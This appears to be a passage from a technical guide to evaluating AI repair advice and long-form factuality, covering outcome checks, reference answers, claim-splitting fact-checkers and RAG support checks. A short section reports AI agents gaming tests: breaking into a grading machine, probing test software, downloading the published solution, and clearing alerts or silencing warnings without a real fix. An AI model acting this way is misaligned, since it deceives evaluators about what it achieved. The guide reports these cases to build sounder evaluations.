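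Whether those 14-check repairs are right depends on who judges them. A researcher who wants a file would consider the problem solved, but the center's operators would not, because an open incident can send a colleague looking for a fault that no longer exists. Developers have to learn about such requirements from the people who run the system, because they can't infer them from the symptom.

The scoring formula in Gao and colleagues' study gives more weight to checks that few attempts pass:

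weight = (1 − pass rate) + 0.1

A check that every agent passes has a weight of 0.1, and one that no agent passes has a weight of 1.1. As a result, several of the strongest combinations averaged only 0.50 on the Pelican task. The weights help separate good agents from each other, but they reflect how rare a success is, not how much it matters. For a product, it makes more sense to weight each check by the harm a failure would cause.

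Across all 12 tasks, agents passed 91.5 percent of function checks, 80.9 percent of durability checks and 38.9 percent of cleanup checks. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about cleanup in general.

### How outcome checks go wrong

An alert can clear while the system is still broken, because it depends on only one measurement. An agent can clear it by emptying a queue or turning off the traffic that triggered it. According to Fu and colleagues, an earlier benchmark called ITBench counts an incident as fixed once its alert clears. *SREGym* (2026) checks both whether users' requests succeed and the state of the system behind them.

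A system can also recover for reasons unrelated to the repair. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), about sixty faults arrive in an hour, and the test software removes each one after four to twelve minutes. An agent gets credit for a repair only if it acted on an affected service before the software removed the fault and the symptom then stayed away. If no symptom ever appeared, the agent must have corrected the faulty code or setting itself. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100 on a scale that also includes recognizing and locating faults. Similarly, a laptop battery that stopped charging because it was hot will start again once it cools, whatever the assistant advised, so a user's report that a fix worked is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

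A repair can pass its tests without doing everything it was supposed to do. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines three programs that write patches for reported software bugs. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, accepts a patch if it passes selected test files. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8 percent of the accepted patches failed.

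They then generated new tests to compare each accepted patch with the developers' own patch, and found differences in behavior for 29.6 percent of the accepted patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11 percent of all accepted patches were incorrect. One bug made a geometry program report imaginary coordinates when there were none. The generated patch stopped the false error by switching off the check in that mode, so the program would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. The patch passes a test for the reported symptom, and only a test with an imaginary coordinate reveals the mistake. These programs are old by now, but any repair that silences a warning still needs a test with input that should trigger the warning.

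A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct repair either. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 302 incidents from a demonstration shop made up of many small services and listed valid and invalid repairs for each. The strongest models, which could look up similar material, named the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when a method identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid repair in 39.5 to 62.0 percent of cases. A typical mistake was to restart a service when the problem was in the system that looks up network addresses.

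Part of that gap could come from valid repairs missing from the lists. Qi and colleagues replayed one model's choices on the live system and found that 146 of the 302 were both on the valid list and successful. That count leaves out repairs not on the list, so it cannot show whether any of them would have worked. *SREGym* found that agents often gave a correct diagnosis but lost the mark because their wording did not match the expected label. A developer should therefore grade the diagnosis (S1) by its meaning and separately from the repair (S2 to S4).

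Finally, an agent may interfere with the test. In an early version of one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine. Gao and colleagues found 22 commands that agents used to probe the test software, and one agent downloaded the published solution. The grading software and the reference repair should be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### Advice that nobody can carry out

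A developer cannot always test the advice by trying the repair, because the device may be a water-damaged phone or a failing drive that will survive only one attempt. The next best option is to compare the advice with an expert's.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, did this for 991 questions from the discussion site Reddit. Of these, 350 concern data recovery, 335 phones and 306 computers. For each field, a technician with more than ten years' experience wrote the solutions and a second expert reviewed them, revising about 3 percent. Six models answered every question in English and in Bangla. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, then scored each answer on four criteria. Correctness, completeness and practicality run from 1 to 5, and safety is 0 or 1. Only the correctness score uses the technician's solution. The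 overall score is

(correctness/5 + completeness/5 + practicality/5 + safety) / 4

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score in every field, reaching 0.84 for data recovery in English. Phone repair was the hardest field for nearly every model and the least safe. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all had safety scores below 0.25 there, so the judge considered more than three quarters of their answers potentially harmful. Answers were generally worse in Bangla than in English. For computer repair, the average correctness score fell from 3.0 to 2.6.

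The results for battery and charging problems are the closest to the laptop example. The first four columns of scores below cover 53 computer questions, and the last covers 31 questions about phone batteries. All the questions are in English.

| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Practicality | Safety | Safety, phone batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
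| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The rows are ordered by overall score on the computer questions. Llama 4 comes third, with 0.63, despite having the lowest correctness and completeness, because its answers were safer than those of the three models below it.

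Averaging the four criteria can give a dangerous answer a higher score than a safe one. A dangerous answer with full marks on the other three criteria scores 0.75, while a safe answer with 3 out of 5 on each of them scores 0.70. For repair advice, it is better to fail any unsafe answer, whatever its other scores.

Many of the mistakes concern the order of steps, and a repair can fail because one step came too early, even if every step belongs in it. Models sometimes recommended disk repair tools before telling the user to copy the failing drive, although such tools can destroy the data the user wants back. Gao and colleagues saw the same mistake in agents repairing a database. Opening the database before saving its recovery log can delete the records needed for the repair, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of destructive diagnosis in at least one attempt.

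### One reference solution, several valid repairs

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a fault can have several valid repairs, depending on the device model, the tools at hand and the user's skill. But their judge compares each answer with a single technician's solution, and gives full marks for correctness only if the answer covers nearly all the important points in that solution. An answer that describes another valid repair may therefore lose marks, a problem that checking whether the repair works would avoid.

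The scores fit that explanation but do not prove it. On the computer battery questions, GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 for completeness, which the judge assessed without the technician's solution, and 3.2 for correctness. The model may have proposed valid repairs that the technician had not mentioned, or its answers may have contained mistakes that the judge noticed only with an expert's solution beside them. To tell which, technicians would have to read the low-scoring answers and mark the ones that would work.

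Customer support for a cloud computing service provides better evidence. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked how to tell which tables had already been synchronized. Three replies were valid, including asking whether the customer was using an offline task and pointing to a management page. The log contained only the first of these, so a grader that relied on the log would mark the other two wrong.

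The researchers collected more valid replies for each question and had people review every addition to the test set. They then scored the same models against the single logged reply and against the best match in the larger set.

| Version of the model | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.178 | 0.299 |
| Trained to imitate logged replies | 0.193 | 0.293 |
| Also trained on reasoning and planning | 0.242 | 0.337 |

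All the scores rise with more references, partly because taking the best of several comparisons can never lower a score. The change in ranking is more informative: training on logged replies seems to improve the model when there is one reference, but the trained model scores very slightly worse than the original when there are several. The difference is too small to prove harm, but the apparent improvement may be little more than closer imitation of the logged replies.

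### Finding the right procedure in a manual

When a manufacturer has documented its repairs, a developer can grade an answer by the steps it contains. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) does this for a naval system built by the Italian company Fincantieri. The system has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, and many faults share the same symptoms. The researchers chose 25 sets of symptoms and wrote four questions about each, two in the manual's terms and two in everyday synonyms. One question in each pair named the right document. A RAG system searched the manuals and wrote the answers.

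The search step included the right passage among the four it retrieved in only 41 percent of attempts with the manual's terms and 19 percent with synonyms. Rossi and colleagues then read the answers from the best model, a version of Qwen small enough to run on the company's own machines, and sorted them by whether they contained the required steps.

| Question | All steps | Some steps | Wrong procedure |
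|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Synonyms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Synonyms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

The last row describes most users of a support assistant, who do not know the maker's vocabulary or which manual applies. A test set written by engineers in the language of the manual would therefore make the assistant look much better than it is.

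Counting steps also revealed errors that a general similarity score had hidden. Three LLM judges rated how close each answer was to the documented procedure, from 1 to 10. Their ratings fell only slightly as the questions became vaguer, while the share of wrong procedures rose from 8 to 56 percent. Two procedures for the same pump can share most of their wording and still repair different faults.

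With the best kind of question, 28 percent of all answers were complete but contained extra steps. An extra step might be harmless, wasteful or dangerous, so a grader needs a rule for it. The researchers, not the company's engineers, sorted the answers, which makes the line between a harmless addition and a mistake less certain.

### A checklist for the charging problem

A step checklist for S1 to S4 needs to cover what the answer must contain, what it must not contain, and what order the steps must follow. Each required entry should describe what a step achieves without specifying how to do it. Otherwise the checklist would accept only one method, as a single reference answer does.

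Suppose the laptop's charge limit can be turned off in either the power app or the firmware menu. Answer A is the assistant's original reply, S1 to S4. Answer B reads: "A charge cap is on. Restart, open the firmware menu and turn it off. If charging still stops at 80 percent, contact support."

| Entry | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Required: names a charge limit as the likely cause | Yes (S1) | Yes |
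| Required: gives a way to switch the limit off on this laptop | Yes, two (S2 and S3) | Yes, one |
| Required: gives a next step if charging still stops at 80 percent | Yes (S4) | Yes, support |
| Forbidden: names an app or menu that this laptop lacks | Absent | Absent |
| Forbidden: erases data, or replaces the battery without evidence of a fault | Absent | Absent |
| Forbidden: installs firmware for another model | Absent | Absent |
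| Order: the setting comes before any firmware update | Yes (S2 and S3, then S4) | No update, so the rule does not apply |
| Result | 3 of 3, pass | 3 of 3, pass |

An answer passes if it has every required entry, no forbidden ones and the right order. Both answers pass. If the grader had used Answer A as its reference and counted matching statements, Answer B would have scored 2 out of 4, because nothing in it matches S2 or S4.

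An answer that recommended the firmware update before the setting would fail, even though it contained the same steps as Answer A. The update takes longer and is harder to undo, and most users with this symptom would not need it. It could also reset the charge limit, and then nobody would know what had caused the problem.

A developer who has test laptops can check more than the checklist does by trying both answers on them. On a laptop with the limit switched on, both answers should restore full charging, and the laptop should still charge fully after a restart. On a second laptop, where a bug in the old firmware stops charging at 80 percent, Answer A should fix the fault through S4, while Answer B sends the user to support. The developer should decide before the test whether that referral counts as a pass, which depends on the product.

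## Splitting a long answer into claims and checking each one

Users cannot settle S5, the statement that keeping the charge limit slows battery ageing, by trying it on a test laptop, and a biography or an account of a historical event has no steps to try. The usual way to check such text is to split it into claims and look for evidence on each one. This also shows where the errors are, unlike a single grade for the whole answer.

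The method has five steps.

1. Extract the claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and she won two Nobel Prizes" contains two.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "She won two Nobel Prizes" becomes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes." Researchers call this decontextualization.
3. Search for evidence, either on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
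5. Combine the labels into a score for the answer.

Language models usually do every step except the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used a small model to split answers into claims and then revise those claims. The model replaced pronouns and incomplete names, restored missing times, causes and comparisons, and added background needed to understand a claim. This method checks claims against outside evidence. Checking whether they are supported by the documents given to the model, or by the page it cites, is a separate task.

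### From biographies to general answers

FActScore, from 2023, split model-written biographies into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, from 2024, checked facts against Google search results instead, added a rewriting step and a relevance check, and included a form of recall in its score. Both extracted every statement, including opinions. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. Its extraction model also receives the neighboring sentences, so it can replace pronouns during extraction. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

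*FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation this procedure needs. A model extracts claims from long stretches of text at once and labels the easy ones using only what it learned in training. If it gives a label a high enough probability, the software doesn't search for evidence on that claim. For the other claims, the software fetches whole web pages. On 400 annotated answers, the average score was 0.792 from human labels, 0.780 from FaStFact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. FaStFact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. The annotators seem to have started from FaStFact's claims and corrected them, which would favor FaStFact in this comparison.

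*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a repair step to SAFE. Three language models check for claims that have lost a condition or a comparison, and for links between sentences that are missing from the claims. A model then rewrites the faulty claims and adds the missing ones. On answers chosen because they were hard to split, the repair step cut the share of incomplete claims from 57 to 23 percent.

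*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the newest comparison and trains a small model to run the whole procedure. The model groups claims about the same person or event, labels a group from memory when its confidence is high, and otherwise runs a search for the group. It keeps short notes on the evidence to use when checking later claims. The table shows results on FaStFact's annotated answers and includes VeriFastScore, a faster relative of VeriScore. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

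| Method | Unsupported claims wrongly passed | Macro-F1 | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 62 | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 61 | 19 |
| FActScore | 47% | 65 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 42% | 72 | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 65 | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 74 | 3 |

(The search counts are averages over this dataset and another.)

Even the best methods accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims as supported. Claude Opus 4.8 without search had a higher macro-F1 than any of the older methods with search, but those methods ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. The figures cover only claims worded similarly to an annotator's, so a method that splits text differently is judged on fewer claims.

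*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore and found the opposite kind of error. Two people labeled 300 claims and agreed on 78 percent of them, so many of the labels were hard to decide. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. These are shares of its verdicts, not true-positive and true-negative rates. VeriScore was therefore mostly too strict in the audit. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, it let half the unsupported claims through, though the two studies used different texts and reference labels.

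### Opinions, repeats and lost conditions

If the extraction step keeps an opinion, the search finds no evidence for it and the answer's score drops, even though an opinion is not a factual error. Song and colleagues found "I am 1000% better" among SAFE's claims, as well as "3.2 is a number", which raises the score without adding useful information. Splitting too finely can also count one fact several times. From a sentence about Longwood House, SAFE produced separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

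VeriScore's extractor avoids most of this. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. But both annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items were not claims. Extraction also varies, with two runs on the same answer giving identical lists less than half the time.

How often splitting fails depends on the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims, mostly from encyclopedia-style answers. One misstated the original answer, and 13 did not make sense on their own. Liu and colleagues examined 451 claims that SAFE extracted from answers to real users' questions and found that 12.7 percent were incomplete, about half of them because they had lost a condition. According to one answer, for example, the price of gold could drop by 20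 to 50 percent or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. The extracted claim included the drop but omitted the condition.

Splitting an answer into claims can drop the conditions attached to them, which can make the answer look more accurate than it is. When people restored the missing context, the label changed for 24.9 percent of the repaired claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply, and the number of contradicted claims rose.

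Some statements lose their main claim when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without finding any evidence that the victory strengthened the reputation.

The splitting model can also replace information in the answer with information from its training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes extracted claims that contradict the passage they came from. If an answer gives a wrong date and the splitting model corrects it, the error disappears before anyone checks it. The paper did not measure how often this happens in practice. A developer can look for such changes by comparing each extracted claim with the original answer before searching for evidence.

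### Context that changes the claim

Splitting an answer into claims removes context, and rewriting the claims restores some of it. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) shows how the two steps can work against each other. In its example, a biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino wrongly calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema.

| Claim after splitting | Verdict | Claim after adding context | Verdict |
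|---|---|---|---|
| He was a director. | True | Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. | False |
| He worked in 1930s cinema. | False | Quentin Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director. | False |
| He was highly influential in the field of directing. | True | Quentin Tarantino was highly influential in the field of directing in the 1930s. | False |

The original sentence gets only the decade wrong. Two of the three short claims are correct, but none of the rewritten ones are, because each one now repeats the mistake. Leaving out the context doesn't solve this, because "He was a director" could be about anyone.

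DnDScore gives the checking model the short claim, the longer version and the reference document. The model must judge only the short claim, using the longer version to understand it. In one case the short claim was that a Mexican wrestler began his wrestling career. The rewriting model had added another wrestler's real name, which made the longer version false. DnDScore still passed the short claim, which was true.

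On the same set of biographies, the average score ranged from 33.0 percent with plain short claims to 61.5 percent with one form of DnDScore. When adding context changed a verdict, it was mostly from "false" to "true", often because the checker could tell who a pronoun referred to. The score depends heavily on the procedure, but the comparison does not show which score is closest to the truth.

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning, and there is no general fix yet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting preserves truth. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) still uses splitting but scores the evidence against the full original claim. Among the methods *TriQua* (2026) compared, VeriScore produced the claims that best stood alone, but the original text entailed them less often.

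### When the search finds too little

Search engines return a snippet of each page, typically about 24 words, and many checkers read nothing else. Wan and colleagues give the claim "The global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015." VeriScore's snippets had growth figures for other periods, so it could not decide. FaStFact found a page with yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. It rejected the claim because growth varied from 59 percent in the first year to 14 percent in the last. That reasoning reads the claim as 27 percent every single year. The more natural reading is an average, and the average is also wrong:

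(1,424 / 297)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent a year

A checker can find the right page and still misjudge a claim. Pages about Albert Einstein mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize and its presentation in 1922, so a checker can easily misread them when it tests a claim about the year. Zheng and colleagues use this example to explain why EAVer did worst on claims in which it had medium confidence. It labeled 67 percent of those correctly, compared with 85 percent of high-confidence claims and 80 percent of low-confidence ones. Low-confidence claims often contained a rare name or technical term, which narrowed the search.

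The choice of source can change a score more than the choice of model does. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Scores based on different sources are therefore not comparable.

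### "No evidence found" and "false"

A claim is contradicted if evidence conflicts with it. If the search finds nothing either way, the claim may be false, or true but recorded somewhere the search did not reach. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using Google results. The results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. If the search results were accurate, the labels show only that between 3 and 45 percent of the claims were false.

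Most frameworks score an undecided claim as false. The last row describes a method from *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026).

| Framework | Labels | Effect of "no evidence found" |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, DnDScore | True, false | No separate label, so the claim counts as an error unless the checker calls it true |
| SAFE | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Counts as an error |
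| VeriScore | Supported, contradicted, inconclusive | Counts as an error, merged with "contradicted" |
| FaStFact | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, unverifiable | Counts as an error, but "unverifiable" claims drop out |
| VeriFact | Supported, contradicted, undecided | Counts as an error |
| Jafari and colleagues | Supported, contradicted, not supported | Counts as an error, with a separate rate for contradictions |

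For a product, it is better to report the three counts separately, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an undecided one needs a better search, more cautious wording or an expert.

A missing record is stronger evidence against a claim when we would expect to find a record if the claim were true. If a laptop maker's manual lists every menu entry, an entry's absence from the manual is good evidence that it does not exist. Song and colleagues could find nothing for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Few web pages would mention this even if it were true, so the failed search proves little.

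### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and N the number of unsupported ones. Precision is the share of claims that have support:

P = S / (S + N)

An answer with one true claim has perfect precision, however much it leaves out. SAFE therefore introduced recall at K, where K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

R = min(S / K, 1)

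F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

For an answer with 18 supported claims, 2 unsupported claims and K = 24, precision is 18/20 = 0.90 and recall is 18/24 = 0.75. F1@K is then 1.35/1.65, or 0.82.

Whoever runs the evaluation chooses K. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each kind of request, which was 11 for a set of everyday chatbot requests and 32 for questions that ask for detailed explanations. The answer above scores 0.95 with K = 11 and 0.69 with K = 32. The median also depends on which models are tested, so adding wordy models can raise K and lower the scores of all the others. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

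Recall at K also ignores excess, so 100 supported claims earn the same recall as 24. FaStFact penalizes both directions:

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

K′ is the number of claims that annotators find in that answer, and γ sets how steep the penalty is. This formula penalizes a checker that extracts the same fact several times. But it no longer measures whether the answer is complete, because a one-sentence answer with one true claim has K′ = 1 and gets full recall.

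### Deciding what belongs in the answer

Precision suits requests with many good answers, such as "Name three cities in Europe", because a checker can confirm each claim without a list of every acceptable answer.

However, a model can score high on precision by saying little. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, one model trained for accuracy answered biography requests so briefly that it averaged 0.4 supported claims per reply. It had the highest precision of six models and the lowest F1@K. A model can also raise its precision by adding true claims that have nothing to do with the question. When the researchers stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, the precision of the models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. Those drops are upper limits, because only 55 percent of the claims removed by the model that judged relevance were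 actually irrelevant.

Measuring recall requires someone to decide what a good answer includes. When Liu and colleagues built a test set for recall, they removed questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" because nobody could list everything a good answer might contain. They took the reference facts from four language models' answers for 649 of the remaining questions, and from popular human answers for 447 questions from Reddit. GPT-4o's precision was similar on the two sets, at 85 and 81 percent, but its recall was 77 percent on the first and 17 percent on the second. Some of the first set's reference facts came from GPT-4o's own answers, and the human answers were more varied. A low recall score may therefore reflect the choice of reference facts as much as the quality of the answer.

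Jafari and colleagues build the list from retrieved documents and weight each fact by importance. A language model rates the fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). The ratings r and s are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

α and β set how much each rating matters. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts. Two replies to the charging problem compare as follows on an invented list of facts, with α = β = 1.

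| Reference fact | Relevance, salience | Importance | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A setting limits the charge | 5, 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| How to switch it off | 5, 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| The limit slows ageing | 3, 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| The battery's capacity | 1, 2 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| The app's release date | 1, 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Plain recall | | | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weighted recall | | | 0.76 | 0.24 |

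Reply B scores higher on plain recall, even though it does not tell the user how to solve the problem. Applying the weights reverses the order. The weights still depend on a model's rating of what matters, so a developer should read the list before trusting the score.

Jafari and colleagues tested six older models and found that they covered the few most important facts better than the full list. They also concluded that models do better on precision than on recall. That held for all six models on biographies and on a mixed set of writing requests, but three had higher recall than precision on detailed factual questions. The scores were very low. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 8 percent on biographies, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35 percent for the same model on a similar set of requests. The two teams used different evidence, so neither figure measures the model's accuracy alone.

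### True claims that mislead together

An answer can have perfect precision and still leave the reader with a false belief. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context justify, whether or not the individual statements are true. Psychologists call the deliberate form paltering (*JANUS*, 2026). In a support answer, the cause is more likely to be an omission.

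Suppose the assistant had replied, "A battery that stops charging early may be worn out. Worn-out batteries can swell. A swollen battery can catch fire." Each claim could pass a check, but the user would probably conclude that the laptop is dangerous. The reply leaves out that a common setting stops charging at exactly 80 percent.

Checking claims separately cannot detect this, so a developer also needs to check them together. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, gives an LLM judge all the facts from a news article and the subset that remained after a discussion, then asks whether the subset alone would significantly mislead a reader. Misleading subsets were more common when fewer facts remained, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.3. Losing a caveat or counterevidence could mislead a reader even when many other facts remained. For the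 laptop, the judge would need the maker's full list of causes as well as the reply.

### Checking S5 and setting S6 aside

S5 is "Keeping the limit slows battery ageing." It is a claim about batteries in general, so outside evidence can settle it. On its own, it doesn't specify the limit or what the slower ageing is compared with. A better version is "Keeping a laptop's lithium-ion battery at or below 80 percent charge slows its ageing compared with regularly charging it to 100 percent."

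The rewriting should stop there. "The limit that your employer set will double the life of your battery" adds a cause and an amount that the assistant never stated, and either could be false while S5 is true. To be safe, the checker can receive the original sentence along with the longer version, as in DnDScore.

The checker should search for tests that kept similar batteries at different charge levels and measured how much capacity they lost over time. A snippet such as "Tips for a longer battery life" isn't enough to judge the claim, so the checker has to read the full page. The checker can then choose from the following labels.

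| Evidence found | Label for S5 |
|---|---|
| Comparable batteries lost less capacity with the limit | Supported |
| Comparable batteries lost as much or more capacity with the limit | Contradicted |
| Good tests disagree | Undecided, conflicting evidence |
| Pages discuss only heat, or a different battery chemistry | Undecided, not enough evidence |

S5 might mislead even if it is supported, because the user may give up a fifth of the charge for a tiny benefit. The checker should therefore note the size of the effect if the source reports it.

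S6 is "On a machine that stays on a desk, I would leave the limit on." An extractor might turn this into "Leaving the limit on is best for a desktop-bound laptop" and search for it. If the search found nothing, the precision of an answer whose other five statements were all supported would drop from 1 to 5/6 (0.83), even though the answer contained no factual error. If the search found a page with the same advice, S6 would wrongly count as a fact. S5 already contains the factual part of the advice. The rest is a preference, which needs a different kind of judgement and should stay out of both S and N.

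## Tying answers to retrieved documents

A checker can use the web to settle a general claim such as S5, but the web is unreliable for checking the menus of one laptop model. The maker's documents are better evidence, and a support assistant usually already has them. When a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers from passages of those documents, a checker can compare the answer with the same passages instead of searching for evidence.

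Tying an answer to retrieved documents changes the question from whether the answer is true to whether it follows from those documents. The second question is easier because the evidence is short and at hand, so a program can check every answer. It is also narrower, because an answer that follows from wrong documents will pass the check and still be wrong.

### From documents to a prompt

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about French tax law. Most of its steps are common to other RAG systems.

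1. Split the documents into passages. A bad cut can separate a rule from its exception, so that the model sees only the rule.
2. Search the passages in two ways. A keyword search called BM25 favors passages that share words with the question, especially rare ones, so it is good at finding an error code. The other search uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. It can match "charge cap" to a page that says "battery-care limit".
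3. Combine the two rankings and keep the best few results, in this case five articles of the tax code.
4. Put those results into the prompt along with the question, usually with an instruction to answer only from them.

The tax system combines the rankings with a formula called reciprocal-rank fusion:

score = 1 / (k + r₁) + 1 / (k + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are a passage's positions in the two rankings, and k is a constant, often 60. With k = 60, a passage that comes third in both rankings gets a score of 2/63, or 0.0317. It beats a passage that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other, which gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.

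In some newer systems, an AI agent runs its own searches and decides which files to open. The developer then needs a log of what the agent read in order to check the answer against it.

### Separate checks for separate faults

| Check | What the checker compares | Fault it finds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search check | The retrieved passages with the passage known to hold the answer | Missing evidence | The search returns pages about chargers and none about the charge limit |
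| Support check | The answer with the retrieved passages | Added or distorted claims | The page puts the switch in the power app, but the reply puts it in the display settings |
| Relevance check | The answer with the question | An irrelevant or incomplete reply | The reply correctly quotes the battery's capacity |

A reply can pass the support and relevance checks even when the search failed. If the search returns the manual for a similar laptop, the reply may follow from that manual and address the question but give steps that don't work. Only the search check detects this fault, and it requires a test set in which someone has marked the passage needed to answer each question. The usual measure is the share of questions for which the search returns that passage. That share was 99 percent for the tax system and at best 41 percent for the naval manuals that Rossi and colleagues studied.

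When an answer is marked wrong, the mark does not show what failed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) lists several possible causes. The system may not find the evidence, or may find it but not pass the relevant part to the model. The model may misread the evidence or put the answer in the wrong format. The grader may also reject a good answer.

Giving a model only the documents it needs and measuring how much its accuracy improves can help narrow down the source of its errors. Sánchez, of the company Toryx, did this with agents built on six leading models and 41 questions about invented financial files. With only the necessary files, the models answered 83 to 89 percent of the questions correctly. When those files were mixed with many others, accuracy fell by between 4 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol (82.9 to 78.9 percent), and 18 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.2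 to 67.5 percent). The errors that remained with only the necessary files are more likely to come from misreading or from the test itself, since a later audit found that two of the questions were defective.

### Programs that check support

The simplest support checker in wide use is an entailment model, a small model trained on pairs of texts that people have labeled. It takes a passage and a claim and outputs the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The claim counts as supported if the entailment probability is above a threshold the developer sets, such as 0.5. Entailment models need little compute, but many accept only a few hundred tokens at a time.

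*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) traces the development of support checkers, tools that test whether a document supports a claim. MiniCheck (2024), a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, matched GPT-4 at this task. Other developers use an LLM judge, which can follow detailed instructions but costs more. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. These models held the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for support checkers.

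The benchmark's test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and each claim has a source document and a human label. The score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets.

GauntletScore combines three models from different companies. Two fast models check every claim, and a slower one also checks it unless both find it supported with high confidence. The program starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a factor for each model's answer. In a hypothetical case where two answers each favor support by 3 to 1, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The program limits how far any one answer can move the odds, and it counts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. It also stores every answer, so a reviewer can see why a claim failed.

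| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5 |
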